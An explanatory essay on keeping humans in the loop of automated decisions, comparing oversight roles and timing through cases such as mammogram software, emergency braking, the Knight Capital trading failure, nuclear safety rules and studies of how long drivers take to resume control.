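# Keeping humans in the loop: human oversight of AI decisions that can wait and decisions that cannot

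## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the practice of having people watch, check or correct what an AI system does, so that its mistakes do less harm. Lawmakers and AI companies routinely call for it, often under the phrase "human in the loop", which covers arrangements that have little in common. In a breast-screening clinic, software scans a mammogram and marks a possible tumour. A radiologist looks at the image, reads the patient's history and decides whether to call her back for more tests. In a car, software detects a pedestrian stepping off the kerb and decides whether to brake. The radiologist can take ten minutes over the image or come back to it later, while the driver may not have time to move a foot to the pedal. One common proposal is to sort such decisions into two classes, by whether they can wait, and to use a different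 form of oversight for each. Judging that proposal requires exact terms for what the person contributes in each class.

### Gates and switches

With a human in the loop, the system's decision takes effect only if a person contributes to it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default, but a person can stop, change or override it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can step in. *Losing Humanity* (2012), written by Human Rights Watch with a Harvard Law School clinic, applies these categories to robotic weapons: in-the-loop weapons fire only on a human command, on-the-loop weapons select and attack targets while an operator can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons select and attack targets with no human input. Human Rights Watch also cautions that a weapon is effectively out of the loop if its operator's supervision is very limited. This caution applies well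 beyond weapons.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify a person's role by asking whether the process could produce any decision without them. If it could not, the role is constitutive, and Baum and Laux compare it to a gate. If the system produces decisions by default and the person can only prevent or alter them, the role is corrective, and they compare it to a switch. This causal test replaces the terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop, which describe a person's position and are a poor guide to their influence, since someone can watch a screen all day without affecting any decision. The test applies to all the ways the process can run, rather than to a single output. An operator who presses the stop button is necessary to that particular stop but is still a switch, because the machine would have carried on without the operator on every other occasion.

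If an output needs a person's signature before release, its release depends on that person, even if they are bored when they sign. When no signature is needed, a person who watches without intervening makes no causal difference to the output that goes through, but watching is still useful because they would have stopped a bad one.

Suppose the clinic recalls a patient only when a radiologist orders it. The radiologist is in the loop for the recall, but not for the mark on the image, because the software produces the mark whether or not anyone looks. Which of these counts as "the decision" can matter a good deal. Baum and Laux point to a credit-scoring case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. If the clinic then changes only one rule, so that the software files clear-looking scans as normal without a reading, the radiologist is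 no longer in the loop for those patients. The radiologist is on the loop instead if someone can still pull a scan back before the letter goes out.

The car brakes by default, so the driver is not a gate. Baum and Laux argue that the driver is not meaningfully a switch either, because the braking happens too fast for anyone to correct it. They do find an earlier corrective role if a person can adjust the system's sensitivity or the distance at which it triggers. They therefore distinguish three timings of correction: synchronous (before the individual output takes effect), asynchronous (periodic review that changes later behaviour) and anticipatory (limits that a person sets in advance and can revise after seeing how the system behaves). The table applies the whole scheme to both cases.

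| Person's role | Mammogram software | Pedestrian braking |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Radiologist must order the recall | None; the car cannot wait for approval |
| Switch, synchronous | Radiologist can pull back a scan that the software filed as normal | Driver can rarely act in time |
| Switch, asynchronous | Clinic audits missed tumours and has the software retrained | Engineers study logs of late or needless braking and change the software |
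| Switch, anticipatory | Clinic chooses how suspicious a patch must look before the software marks it | A person sets the trigger distance, within legal limits |

Baum and Laux describe all three corrective roles as "on the loop", which stretches the phrase. A driver who chose a trigger distance last month has some control over how the car brakes in general but none over whether it brakes now, so it is clearer to say that the driver is out of the loop for the braking itself. Their scheme rightly does not define the categories by elapsed time. A clinic that holds a week's results and releases them only after a Friday review still has synchronous control, because the reviewer can act before any result takes effect.

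The answer also depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes by itself in an emergency, so the driver has three different roles on one journey. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make the same point with an automated factory line whose products go to a human quality inspector. The same machinery can be treated as part of one system with a human in the loop, or as an automated system followed by a separate human check. Manheim and Homewood treat this as a management choice that affects how the firm runs and documents the line.

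None of this measures how well the person does the job. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a human only as a formality, with no provision for that person's own judgement. Baum and Laux accept that someone who clicks "approve" on everything is a gate, and they conclude that a well-prepared supervisor with a working switch may protect people better. They reserve the term "human oversight" for corrective roles, which oddly means that a radiologist who must sign every report is not, in that capacity, overseeing the software. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which Baum and Laux co-wrote, uses the term more broadly. It defines oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of an AI system by monitoring it and intervening, and its examples include a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a single patient. The broader definition is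 more practical because, in many workplaces, nobody checks the AI's output except the person who signs it.

### Where the vocabulary came from

The engineering idea behind these terms is older than modern AI. It arose in the 1960s, when engineers wanted to operate robot arms on the Moon from Earth, with a delay of more than two seconds before an operator could see the result of each command. Operators could cope by moving the arm a little and waiting, but this was slow. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, proposed letting the distant machine make limited decisions of its own while a person on Earth supervised it. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later recalled in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that the arrangement helped even without a signal delay, in tasks where a distant operator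 would react too slowly to prevent a collision or a dropped object. The practice of leaving the fastest decisions to the machine is therefore about as old as supervisory control itself.

In the late 1970s, the operator of an experimental manipulator at MIT could record a series of commands for taking a nut off a bolt and putting it in a box, then run the whole series with one button. The operator could take back control by pressing "stop" or pulling on the control stick. This is an example of supervisory control, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, defined as the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. They named power plants and modern aircraft among its users. They also noted that such systems need less manual control from the operator but depend on the operator's decisions and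 are vulnerable to errors in those decisions.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, introduced a ten-level scale of automation that engineers still use. At the bottom a person does everything unaided, and at the top the computer acts without regard to the person. The important change is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux point out that this changes the person's role from permitting the action to being able to stop it. If the person is distracted, a level 5 system does nothing, but a level 6 system acts. A revision of the scale published in 2000 also split automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action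 and carrying it out. Mammogram software of the kind described above automates much of the analysis and leaves the choice to the radiologist, whereas emergency braking automates all four stages.

The phrase "human in the loop" came to AI from several sources, with different meanings. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace three in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises grave actions. In machine learning, the human supplies feedback or labels that engineers use to train the model, and may have no control over what the finished system does. Mitchell and colleagues argue that all three meanings now apply to AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps of a task by themselves. Someone who approves an agent's request to delete files is expected to spot danger, is authorising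 the deletion, and may also be producing training data.

Official usage varies too. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared its own terms with those of a 2012 US Defense Department directive, which uses "autonomous weapon system" for weapons with or without a human on the loop. European AI policy took up the vocabulary in 2019, when the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* listed human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop approaches and added "human-in-command", meaning authority over whether and how to use the system.

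### Why have a person there?

The case for human supervision consists of several claims, and one of them can fail while the others stand.

The most familiar reason for keeping a human in the loop is that people can catch errors the machine cannot recognise. Gaube and colleagues say an overseer should detect, among other things, wrong outputs, technical failures, deliberate manipulation and the gradual loss of accuracy that occurs as conditions drift away from those the system learned from. Software may misread an image and still assign full confidence to the result, and someone who reads images differently could expose the mistake. This argument therefore depends on the second look being independent. Baum and Laux contrast a radiologist, who could in principle have reached the same finding from the image alone, with a surgeon whose augmented-reality display shows tissue boundaries classified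 by an AI. If the software draws a boundary in the wrong place, the surgeon may have no other view to compare it with.

People are also supposed to handle situations that the designers did not foresee. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a much-cited paper on industrial control rooms, observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who ends up with an arbitrary collection of the hardest tasks and little support for them. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents. Developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do or every way it might fail, and someone has to judge its actions while it runs. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, goes further and maintains that for the foreseeable future AI alone will not manage many complex or unfamiliar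 situations, so people must keep the final decision. That is an advocate's forecast about capability, and it becomes harder to defend as AI systems improve. Bainbridge's observation holds up better because it requires only that there be some tasks, however few, that the designers could not automate.

Another kind of claim is that people bring values and context. A scan does not show whether a frail patient of ninety would want a biopsy. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that telling a frightened civilian from an enemy fighter requires understanding the person's intentions, and that compassion restrains soldiers from killing in a way that no program would. Part of this argument is a prediction about what machines can do, which evidence could overturn. The other part is moral, and measurements of accuracy cannot settle it. Someone may believe that a human ought to make the decision to kill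 even if a machine would make it more accurately.

A human in the loop may also have the power to stop the system. How demanding this role is depends on what stopping involves, though it looks like the most modest form of control because stopping seems to require less skill than taking over. Bainbridge noted that an automatic system can shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap, but that an aircraft in the air cannot shut down, so someone or something must stabilise it. The person must also be willing to use the power to stop. Human Rights Watch cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons but still wanted them to have a human override. He warned that the override would achieve nothing if the operator merely rubber-stamped each attack.

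Finally, a person can be held to account. Human Rights Watch considered whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot itself could be blamed when a fully autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, and found none of these options satisfactory. Putting a human in or on the loop provides someone to hold responsible, and legal duties of oversight rest partly on that. But Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Having someone to blame in such cases makes nobody safer. Bainbridge also mentions that the public may refuse high-risk systems with no human part in them, which is a reason to have a person present whether or not the person improves anything.

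The main objection to keeping a human in the loop is that the person may be less accurate or slower than the machine. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers miss errors and also add errors and biases of their own. Even a low rate of added errors can outweigh the errors caught. Suppose software gets 2% of its yes-or-no decisions wrong and a reviewer catches half of those mistakes, which corrects 1% of all cases. If the reviewer also wrongly overturns slightly more than 1% of the software's correct decisions, the pair does worse than the software alone, assuming both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. As software becomes more accurate, the reviewer has fewer mistakes to catch and more correct decisions to wrongly overturn.

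Bainbridge argued that slow reactions are only part of the problem with having a person check a computer's decisions. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, weighing more factors by more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, so it is unclear why the operator's opinion should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called the operator's task impossible. She accepted manual shutdown where a process can run on safely for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she held that only a reliable automatic response would do, and that if engineers could not provide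 one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

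## Are urgent decisions and dangerous decisions the same thing?

In *The Future of Human-Machine Interaction*, a 2022 student essay, Olivia Lee sets out the proposal to divide decisions into two classes. The first is "non-immediate" decisions, such as those in data analysis and robotics. The second is decisions that are both time-sensitive and safety-critical, such as those in self-driving cars and aircraft. She illustrates the two classes with diagnosing a tumour and applying a car's emergency brake, respectively.

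For decisions that can wait, Lee wants people and software to consult each other while the system is in use. The software has time to ask an expert, so the difficulty is communication. The expert needs to see how the software reached its output, and the software needs to use the expert's correction. The software also should not ask too often. Lee's ideal robot works alone and calls for help only when it predicts that it is about to reach an irreversible or unsafe state, though she admits this is hard to predict.

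For urgent decisions, Lee wants people to do their work before the system goes into use. Engineers collect data, run simulations and argue about how the machine should handle rare emergencies, and the machine then acts by itself. People on board receive short alerts because they would have no time to read an explanation. Lee takes her reasons largely from a magazine article by William Langewiesche about Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Pilots who seldom fly by hand lose the skill, and those who only watch instruments lose track of what the aircraft is doing. Lee expects the same trouble in cars, where a person who suddenly has to take control may spend the few seconds available just realising something is wrong.

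These reasons make a good case against emergency handovers but a weaker one for leaving the machine alone. Langewiesche quotes Delmar Fadden of Boeing, who said that pilots leave the automation alone 98 percent of the time and must then handle "the 2 percent we couldn't predict". If the designers could not predict an emergency, they could not test for it. Lee acknowledges that hard braking may be the wrong response on ice, on a bend or with a truck close behind. She says people should discuss and test such cases in advance, but this helps only with the cases somebody thinks of.

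Bill Franks, writing for a business audience in *Is Human In The Loop AI Doomed?* (2021), reached a similar conclusion by considering speed and volume. Franks accepts that a doctor can confirm a suspected cancer before surgery, because the number of images each day is limited and the treatment decision can take days, weeks or months. Nobody can approve each of a car's decisions to accelerate, brake or turn. A website also chooses offers for its visitors very quickly and in huge numbers, but a bad offer does little harm. Franks sees serious trouble when decisions are fast, numerous and high in impact all at once, and recommends that people monitor the overall process and keep a switch that can shut it down.

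### Separating time from harm

Franks's website shows that Lee's description of the urgent class combines two properties. A decision is time-critical if its harm would arrive before a competent person could notice, understand and act. A decision is safety-critical if a mistake can cause death, injury or serious damage, however much time there is to make it. A decision can have either property without the other, as the grid shows.

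| | A person has time to act | Harm arrives before a person can act |
|---|---|---|
| **A mistake can kill or injure** | Reading a scan for cancer | Emergency braking |
| **A mistake costs money or convenience** | Recommending a film | Automated share trading |

The film recommendation appears on the left, even though software produces it in a fraction of a second, because placement depends on how soon harm could occur. A poor suggestion can stay on the screen all evening without hurting anyone.

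Lee's scheme groups the cancer scan with the film recommendation because both can wait, but only the scan justifies a specialist's time. Lee also does not classify trading consistently. She lists finance among the fields where experts review the software's output, but later recommends hard cutoffs that stop a trading algorithm at once when it meets unfamiliar conditions, which is sensible for decisions that cannot wait.

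Sorting decisions by harm alone fails in a different case. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) propose a human in the loop where risk is high or medium, and a human on the loop where it is low. This rule separates the scan from the film, but emergency braking is plainly high-risk, so the rule would call for human involvement where a person is too slow to provide it. Kandikatla and Radeljić concede that review can delay urgent decisions, such as those in medical emergencies. They reply that oversight should be proportionate to risk, but that does not help when the risk is high and there is no time.

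### The trading case: Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new code on the firm's order-routing system several days earlier and missed one of its eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker that had once switched the old function on.

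The router was meant to split each customer order into smaller orders and send them to the market until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted completed shares, and it never retested the old function. When customer orders carrying the marker reached the eighth server, the old function started up and kept trading because it could not tell when an order was complete. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. It was left holding about $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of others. The firm lost more than $460 million. Popper (2012) put the rate at about $10 million a minute in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, a newspaper report based on the firm's early estimate. The loss was larger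 than Knight's revenue for the previous quarter, and the firm's shares fell 63% in a day.

No one could have approved those trades individually, but people had more time to act than the speed of the trading suggests. From about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the old function in an error message. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior employees saw a very large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that would stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, gave no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy.

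Staff then tried to find the fault while the router was still running. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

The case involved two kinds of decisions. Sending each order was time-critical, and only an automatic limit could have controlled it. Disconnecting the router was urgent, but people could have done it. If the loss grew at a steady rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. The staff missed that chance because they tried to diagnose the problem first, although they could have stopped the router without a diagnosis.

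### Can the action be undone, and can the system stop?

Besides urgency and potential harm, two other facts affect how much oversight a decision needs. One is whether anyone can undo the action. If a mistake is easy to reverse, a person who steps in late can still repair most of the damage, so a fast machine needs less supervision while it acts.

Share trades are entries in a computer, but how reversible they are depends on a policy choice as well as on technology. After Knight's failure, the New York Stock Exchange identified irregular trading in 140 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Exchange rules allowed a trade to be cancelled only when its price was far enough from a reference price, usually that of the last sale. A notice in the Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ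 OMX BX, Inc* (2010), describes the effort to make those rules clearer. Every trade has another party, who may have acted on it already, so cancelling everything would have moved part of Knight's loss onto others. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, defended the rules afterwards because they gave the market certainty about which trades would stand, according to the law firm CMS's *SEC: Statement on Knight Capital Group trading issue* (2012).

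A medical decision can be reversible if it errs in one direction but not the other. If software wrongly flags a healthy patient, the clinic can cancel the recall, and the patient has suffered some worry and perhaps an extra test. If it wrongly files a cancer as normal, the clinic can correct the file a year later, but the tumour has had a year to grow, so even a decision that can safely wait a week may be dangerous to leave for a year.

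The other missing fact is whether the system has a safe state, a condition it can enter by itself and in which waiting for a person does little harm. A car stopped off the road is in a safe state. Bainbridge pointed out that an aircraft in flight has no equivalent. Reaching a safe state changes the question people face. While a crane is swinging a load towards a wall, someone or something must act at once, but after it has stopped, the crew can take all afternoon to decide what to do next.

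Stopping a system does not always make it safe. Lee's examples of ice and following trucks show that braking can cause a collision, so a car must complete a manoeuvre to reach a safe state. Disconnecting Knight's router would have ended the unwanted orders, which would have been much better than letting them continue. But the firm would still have held billions of dollars of shares whose prices could move against it, and people would have had to work quickly to sell them.

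### Engineers can make time

The time available for a decision depends partly on design, and nuclear engineers have turned this into a rule. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), its current guide for inspectors, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects automatic systems to keep a plant safe for about 30 minutes after a fault without help from the operators. For instance, if cooling water is needed early in an accident, the plant should have enough of it, and the system should start by itself. The Western European regulators' association similarly requires designers to justify any operator action that a reactor needs in the first 30 minutes. In its guide to safety analysis, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asks designers to show that safety systems can cope alone in the short term, with operators contributing in the long term. Its examples of minimum times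 are 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

The half hour rests on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes immediately after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and facing many alarms without yet understanding the situation. Giving them time protects the plant from hasty action as well as slow action. ONR states that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long people need, which would vary with the fault and the plant.

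A designer applies the rule by comparing two times. Measure everything in minutes from the moment the operators learn of the fault. Let *D* be the time they need to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response, *A* the time they need to carry the response out, and *L* the latest moment at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe condition. The design may rely on the operators only if

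max(30, *D*) + *A* < *L*.

Suppose careful analysis shows that operators need 12 minutes to work out what has happened and 10 minutes to act. They would probably finish after 22 minutes, but under the rule, the designer can count on them finishing only after 40. If the plant can last 45 minutes without the action, the design passes. If it can last only 35, the designer has to automate the action or give the plant more capacity, even though a real crew would probably succeed. ONR treats the unused time as a margin for errors in the analysis.

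The rule leaves operators free to help during the half hour. They can start a safety system early or try to restore one that has failed, but the design should prevent them from switching off one that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. ONR also allows exceptions. It may accept that a crane driver can respond in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already in control, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right action is always to stop. An older plant that does not meet the rule needs a specific argument that automation is not reasonably practicable.

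Stock exchanges also create time for decisions. The Federal Register notice describes automatic pauses that halt trading in a single stock across all markets so that investors have time to trade at sensible prices. According to Schapiro's statement, such pauses stopped trading in some stocks during Knight's failure. But an opponent can take time away. Franks imagines a country attacked by a swarm of autonomous drones. Its defenders would lose if a person had to approve each shot. The attacker would have made their decisions about when to fire time-critical, and the defenders could not solve that by redesigning their own equipment.

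### One machine, several kinds of decision

Lee's examples are mostly fields and products, such as data analysis, robotics, cars and aircraft, but a single product makes several kinds of decision. Baum and Laux's car, for example, reroutes unless the driver objects but brakes by itself. Mistakes in those two decisions also have different consequences. A bad route usually means a late arrival, and the car can turn round, but nobody can undo a failure to brake for a child. Even braking varies, since a driver can easily take over slowing for a red light two hundred metres ahead.

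Robotics and medical software also include both decisions that can wait and decisions that cannot. Lee places robotics among the decisions that can wait, which is right for a robot deciding which shelf to tidy next but wrong for a heavy mechanical arm moving towards someone's head. She also places patient monitoring there. A nurse has plenty of time to respond when software detects a decline over several days, but not when it detects a stopped heart.

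The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software differently depending on how urgent the decision is. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance, considers a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce its medical-device requirements against such a program. If a program that otherwise works the same way predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA still oversees it as a device. The law exempts software only if clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that, in the FDA's view, software for time-critical decisions may not allow such a review,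 because the clinician may not have time.

Designers therefore need to classify each decision individually, in the circumstances in which the machine makes it. They need to know how soon harm would occur, how bad it would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether the system could safely stop and wait. None of these has a natural dividing line. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes time pressure as a range, from supervising self-driving vehicles to supervising AI used in courts. The law firm Covington complains that the FDA has still not defined "time critical", which leaves software companies unsure which rules apply to them. ONR's 30-minute figure is somewhat arbitrary, but designers can check a plant against it.

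## Can a supervisor notice a failure and take over in time?

Nuclear plant designers can give operators half an hour by adding water tanks and automatic pumps. Car designers can give drivers far less time, because a car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second. In a typical experiment, a driver reads or plays a game in a simulator while the car drives itself along a motorway. The car detects a crash blocking the lane, sounds a tone and displays a message telling the driver to take over. If the driver does nothing, the car will reach the crash in about seven seconds.

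The driver has to notice the takeover request, understand what is wrong on the road, choose a response and carry it out. A loud tone makes the request easy to notice, but the driver still has to look up to see that a van is overtaking in the next lane before choosing between braking and changing lanes. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a warning can catch a driver's attention and still leave too little time to work out the situation, and that a fast response can produce a clumsy manoeuvre.

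*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on drivers taking back control of a vehicle. It cites experiments in which the time drivers took to get physically ready, such as by putting their hands back on the wheel, changed little from one scenario to another, perhaps because the movement is mostly a reflex. The review therefore measures takeover time from the request to a later point, the driver's first deliberate input, which experimenters usually take to be a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal past 10%.

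The time budget runs from the request to the moment the machine can no longer cope. It has to be longer than the takeover time, because a driver who first touches the brake at the end of the budget will still hit the wreck. The design rule is

time budget = takeover time + buffer,

where the buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre itself. If a driver needs 3 seconds to make a first input and 5 more to change lanes, a car travelling at 100 km/h must make its request at least 220 metres before the obstacle. Its sensors must have recognised the obstacle by then. After a takeover, anyone can calculate the buffer by subtraction. Beforehand, the designer has to predict the takeover time of a driver who may be alert, absorbed in a film or half asleep.

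### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) has the largest collection of takeover times. It includes 520 results from 129 studies, and each result is the mean or median for a group of drivers under one set of conditions. According to Liang and colleagues, the means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72.

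Some long takeover times come from drivers who had no reason to hurry. In the experiment with a mean of 19.8 seconds, drivers had a 60-second countdown. In another experiment, where participants had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign, the mean was 0.87 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, and later when they were holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes. Age had no consistent effect. Takeover time depends partly on how quickly drivers can respond and partly on how quickly they think they need to, and most experiments cannot separate the two.

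Researchers have recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, and 7 seconds is a common choice in experiments. For each of ten studies, Liang and colleagues subtracted the typical takeover time from the recommended budget. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This average is a rough guide, because experimenters can recommend only budgets near those they tried. Two of the ten studies compared 4 seconds with 7 and recommended 7, which does not establish that 7 is enough.

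Averages also hide the slowest drivers. Takeover times are right-skewed, which means that most people respond within a few seconds but some take much longer. One experiment in the review tested older drivers who were reading when the request came. Their mean takeover time was 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. These two figures do not show how many drivers were very slow, so an estimate needs an assumption about the shape of the distribution. A common choice for skewed times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a normal bell curve. Its two parameters are

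σ² = ln(1 + (1.84 / 4.33)²) ≈ 0.166, so σ ≈ 0.41, and

μ = ln(4.33) − σ²/2 ≈ 1.38.

The share of drivers who need more than *t* seconds is the area under the standard bell curve to the right of (ln *t* − μ)/σ. That value is 1.38 for 7 seconds and 2.26 for 10 seconds, so about 8% of drivers need more than 7 seconds and about 1% need more than 10.

A driver who makes a first input before time runs out may still crash. The review describes an experiment in which drivers needed at least 4 seconds after their first input to keep collisions below a limit the researchers had set. The last column of the table applies this 4-second minimum to the same older drivers.

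| Time budget | Drivers with no deliberate input when the budget ends | Drivers with less than 4 seconds left for the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 8% | 76% |
| 10 seconds | 1% | 16% |
| 15 seconds | Less than 0.1% | Less than 1% |

With a 7-second budget, 92% of these drivers would respond before time ran out, but only about a quarter would have 4 seconds left to steer or brake. The exact percentages are not very reliable, partly because the drivers in the experiment faced no immediate danger and might have moved faster with a wreck ahead. The percentages also depend on the choice of distribution, especially for the slowest drivers. A symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gives nearly the same share of drivers who have not responded by 7 seconds (7% instead of 8%), but by 10 seconds the share is one in a thousand instead of about one in eighty. A manufacturer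 with a million cars on the road would need to know which distribution is right, and an experiment on a few dozen people is too small to determine that.

### Why not give every driver a minute?

A very long time budget would give almost every driver enough time to take over, but Liang and colleagues argue that it causes other problems. Drivers who see nothing wrong on the road may treat an early request as a false alarm and ignore it, or return to what they were doing. Liang and colleagues draw this as an upside-down U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows past the takeover time, peak, and then slowly get worse.

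Liang and colleagues offer this curve as a starting point for research and have not measured it. Time budgets that are too short lead to violent steering and collisions, while the evidence against long ones is mostly about comfort, efficiency and attention. People also disagree about what is too long. In one study, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) proposes that the car predict how long the driver will need in each situation, add a buffer and time its request accordingly. Someone engrossed in a film in heavy traffic would get an earlier warning than someone watching an empty road. To work out how large the buffer should be, Liang and colleagues tested 57 drivers in a simulator at 100 km/h. Each driver did a memory task and took control nine times, in light, medium and heavy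 traffic. Every request came 7 seconds before the car would otherwise have crashed. In denser traffic, drivers braked harder, came closer to crashing and were less satisfied with their performance, which suggests that a single fixed budget suits some situations better than others. Buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds gave the best results.

That last finding does not show that a slow driver given a 5-second buffer would manoeuvre equally well. The time budget was always 7 seconds, so only drivers who responded within 2 seconds had a buffer of 5, and these quick responders may also have been more alert or more skilled.

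A more basic limit is that predictions about the driver can lengthen the budget only when the car has advance notice of the problem. The car can request a takeover early for roadworks on its map or for the end of the stretch of motorway it can drive on, but not for a child who has just run into the road.

### Simulators and real roads

Almost all the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected used simulators, because surprising distracted drivers on real roads could cause crashes. The results may not carry over to real driving. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a report on two simulator experiments, gives one reason why drivers may be slower on real roads, where they will go longer without having to intervene. Some of its participants could guess roughly when the next request would come. In the experiment with 57 drivers, each request arrived 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took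 over, and the participants had already practised for ten minutes. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster if they had already done so even once in the same experiment. An owner whose car has driven itself every day for a month without trouble is likely to be much less prepared.

Drivers may also take over faster on the road than in a simulator, because a simulated crash hurts nobody and participants may feel less urgency. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the average in Zhang's collection. If the people at the wheel were test drivers, as is usual in manufacturers' records, they were being paid to watch the road, so we can infer little from their times about how quickly someone reading a book would take over.

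There is now better evidence from ordinary traffic, though it covers cars that require the driver to watch the road throughout. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) collects 16,446 video clips of takeovers by 364 drivers. It examines 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another vehicle, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights. Most laboratory studies measure response time from a takeover request, but many of these drivers took over without one because they did not like what the car was doing. When drivers braked or steered, their first input came before the automation switched off in about two-thirds of cases.

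In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still gaining on the vehicle in front when the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the danger by time to collision, the time until the two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after they had control. The danger typically passed after about two seconds, but in roughly a quarter of cases it had not passed after five. This is direct evidence from real roads that a driver's first input only begins the recovery, and that a car that stops assisting at that moment may do so too early. Wang and Zhou suggest that collision-avoidance systems should keep assessing the danger while the driver's braking takes effect.

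Their data also show why a driver cannot always rely on a warning. In 97 of 323 dangerous cases in which a car was closing fast on a vehicle ahead, the video clearly showed the vehicle, but the car's recorded signals missed it, registered it late or put it in the wrong place. Wang and Zhou could not tell which component was at fault. Software that has not registered an obstacle cannot warn the driver about it, so the driver has to notice the problem unaided.

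These clips include only drivers who noticed a failure and took over, so they cannot be used to measure how often people miss one.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Psychologists began to study that question during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search a screen for submarines before starting to miss them. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one step every second. At irregular intervals the pointer jumped two steps, and the person watching had to press a key. There were twelve double jumps in each half hour of a two-hour watch. People missed about 16% of them in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Their performance held up when Mackworth let them alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, and also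 when he told them after each signal whether they had caught it.

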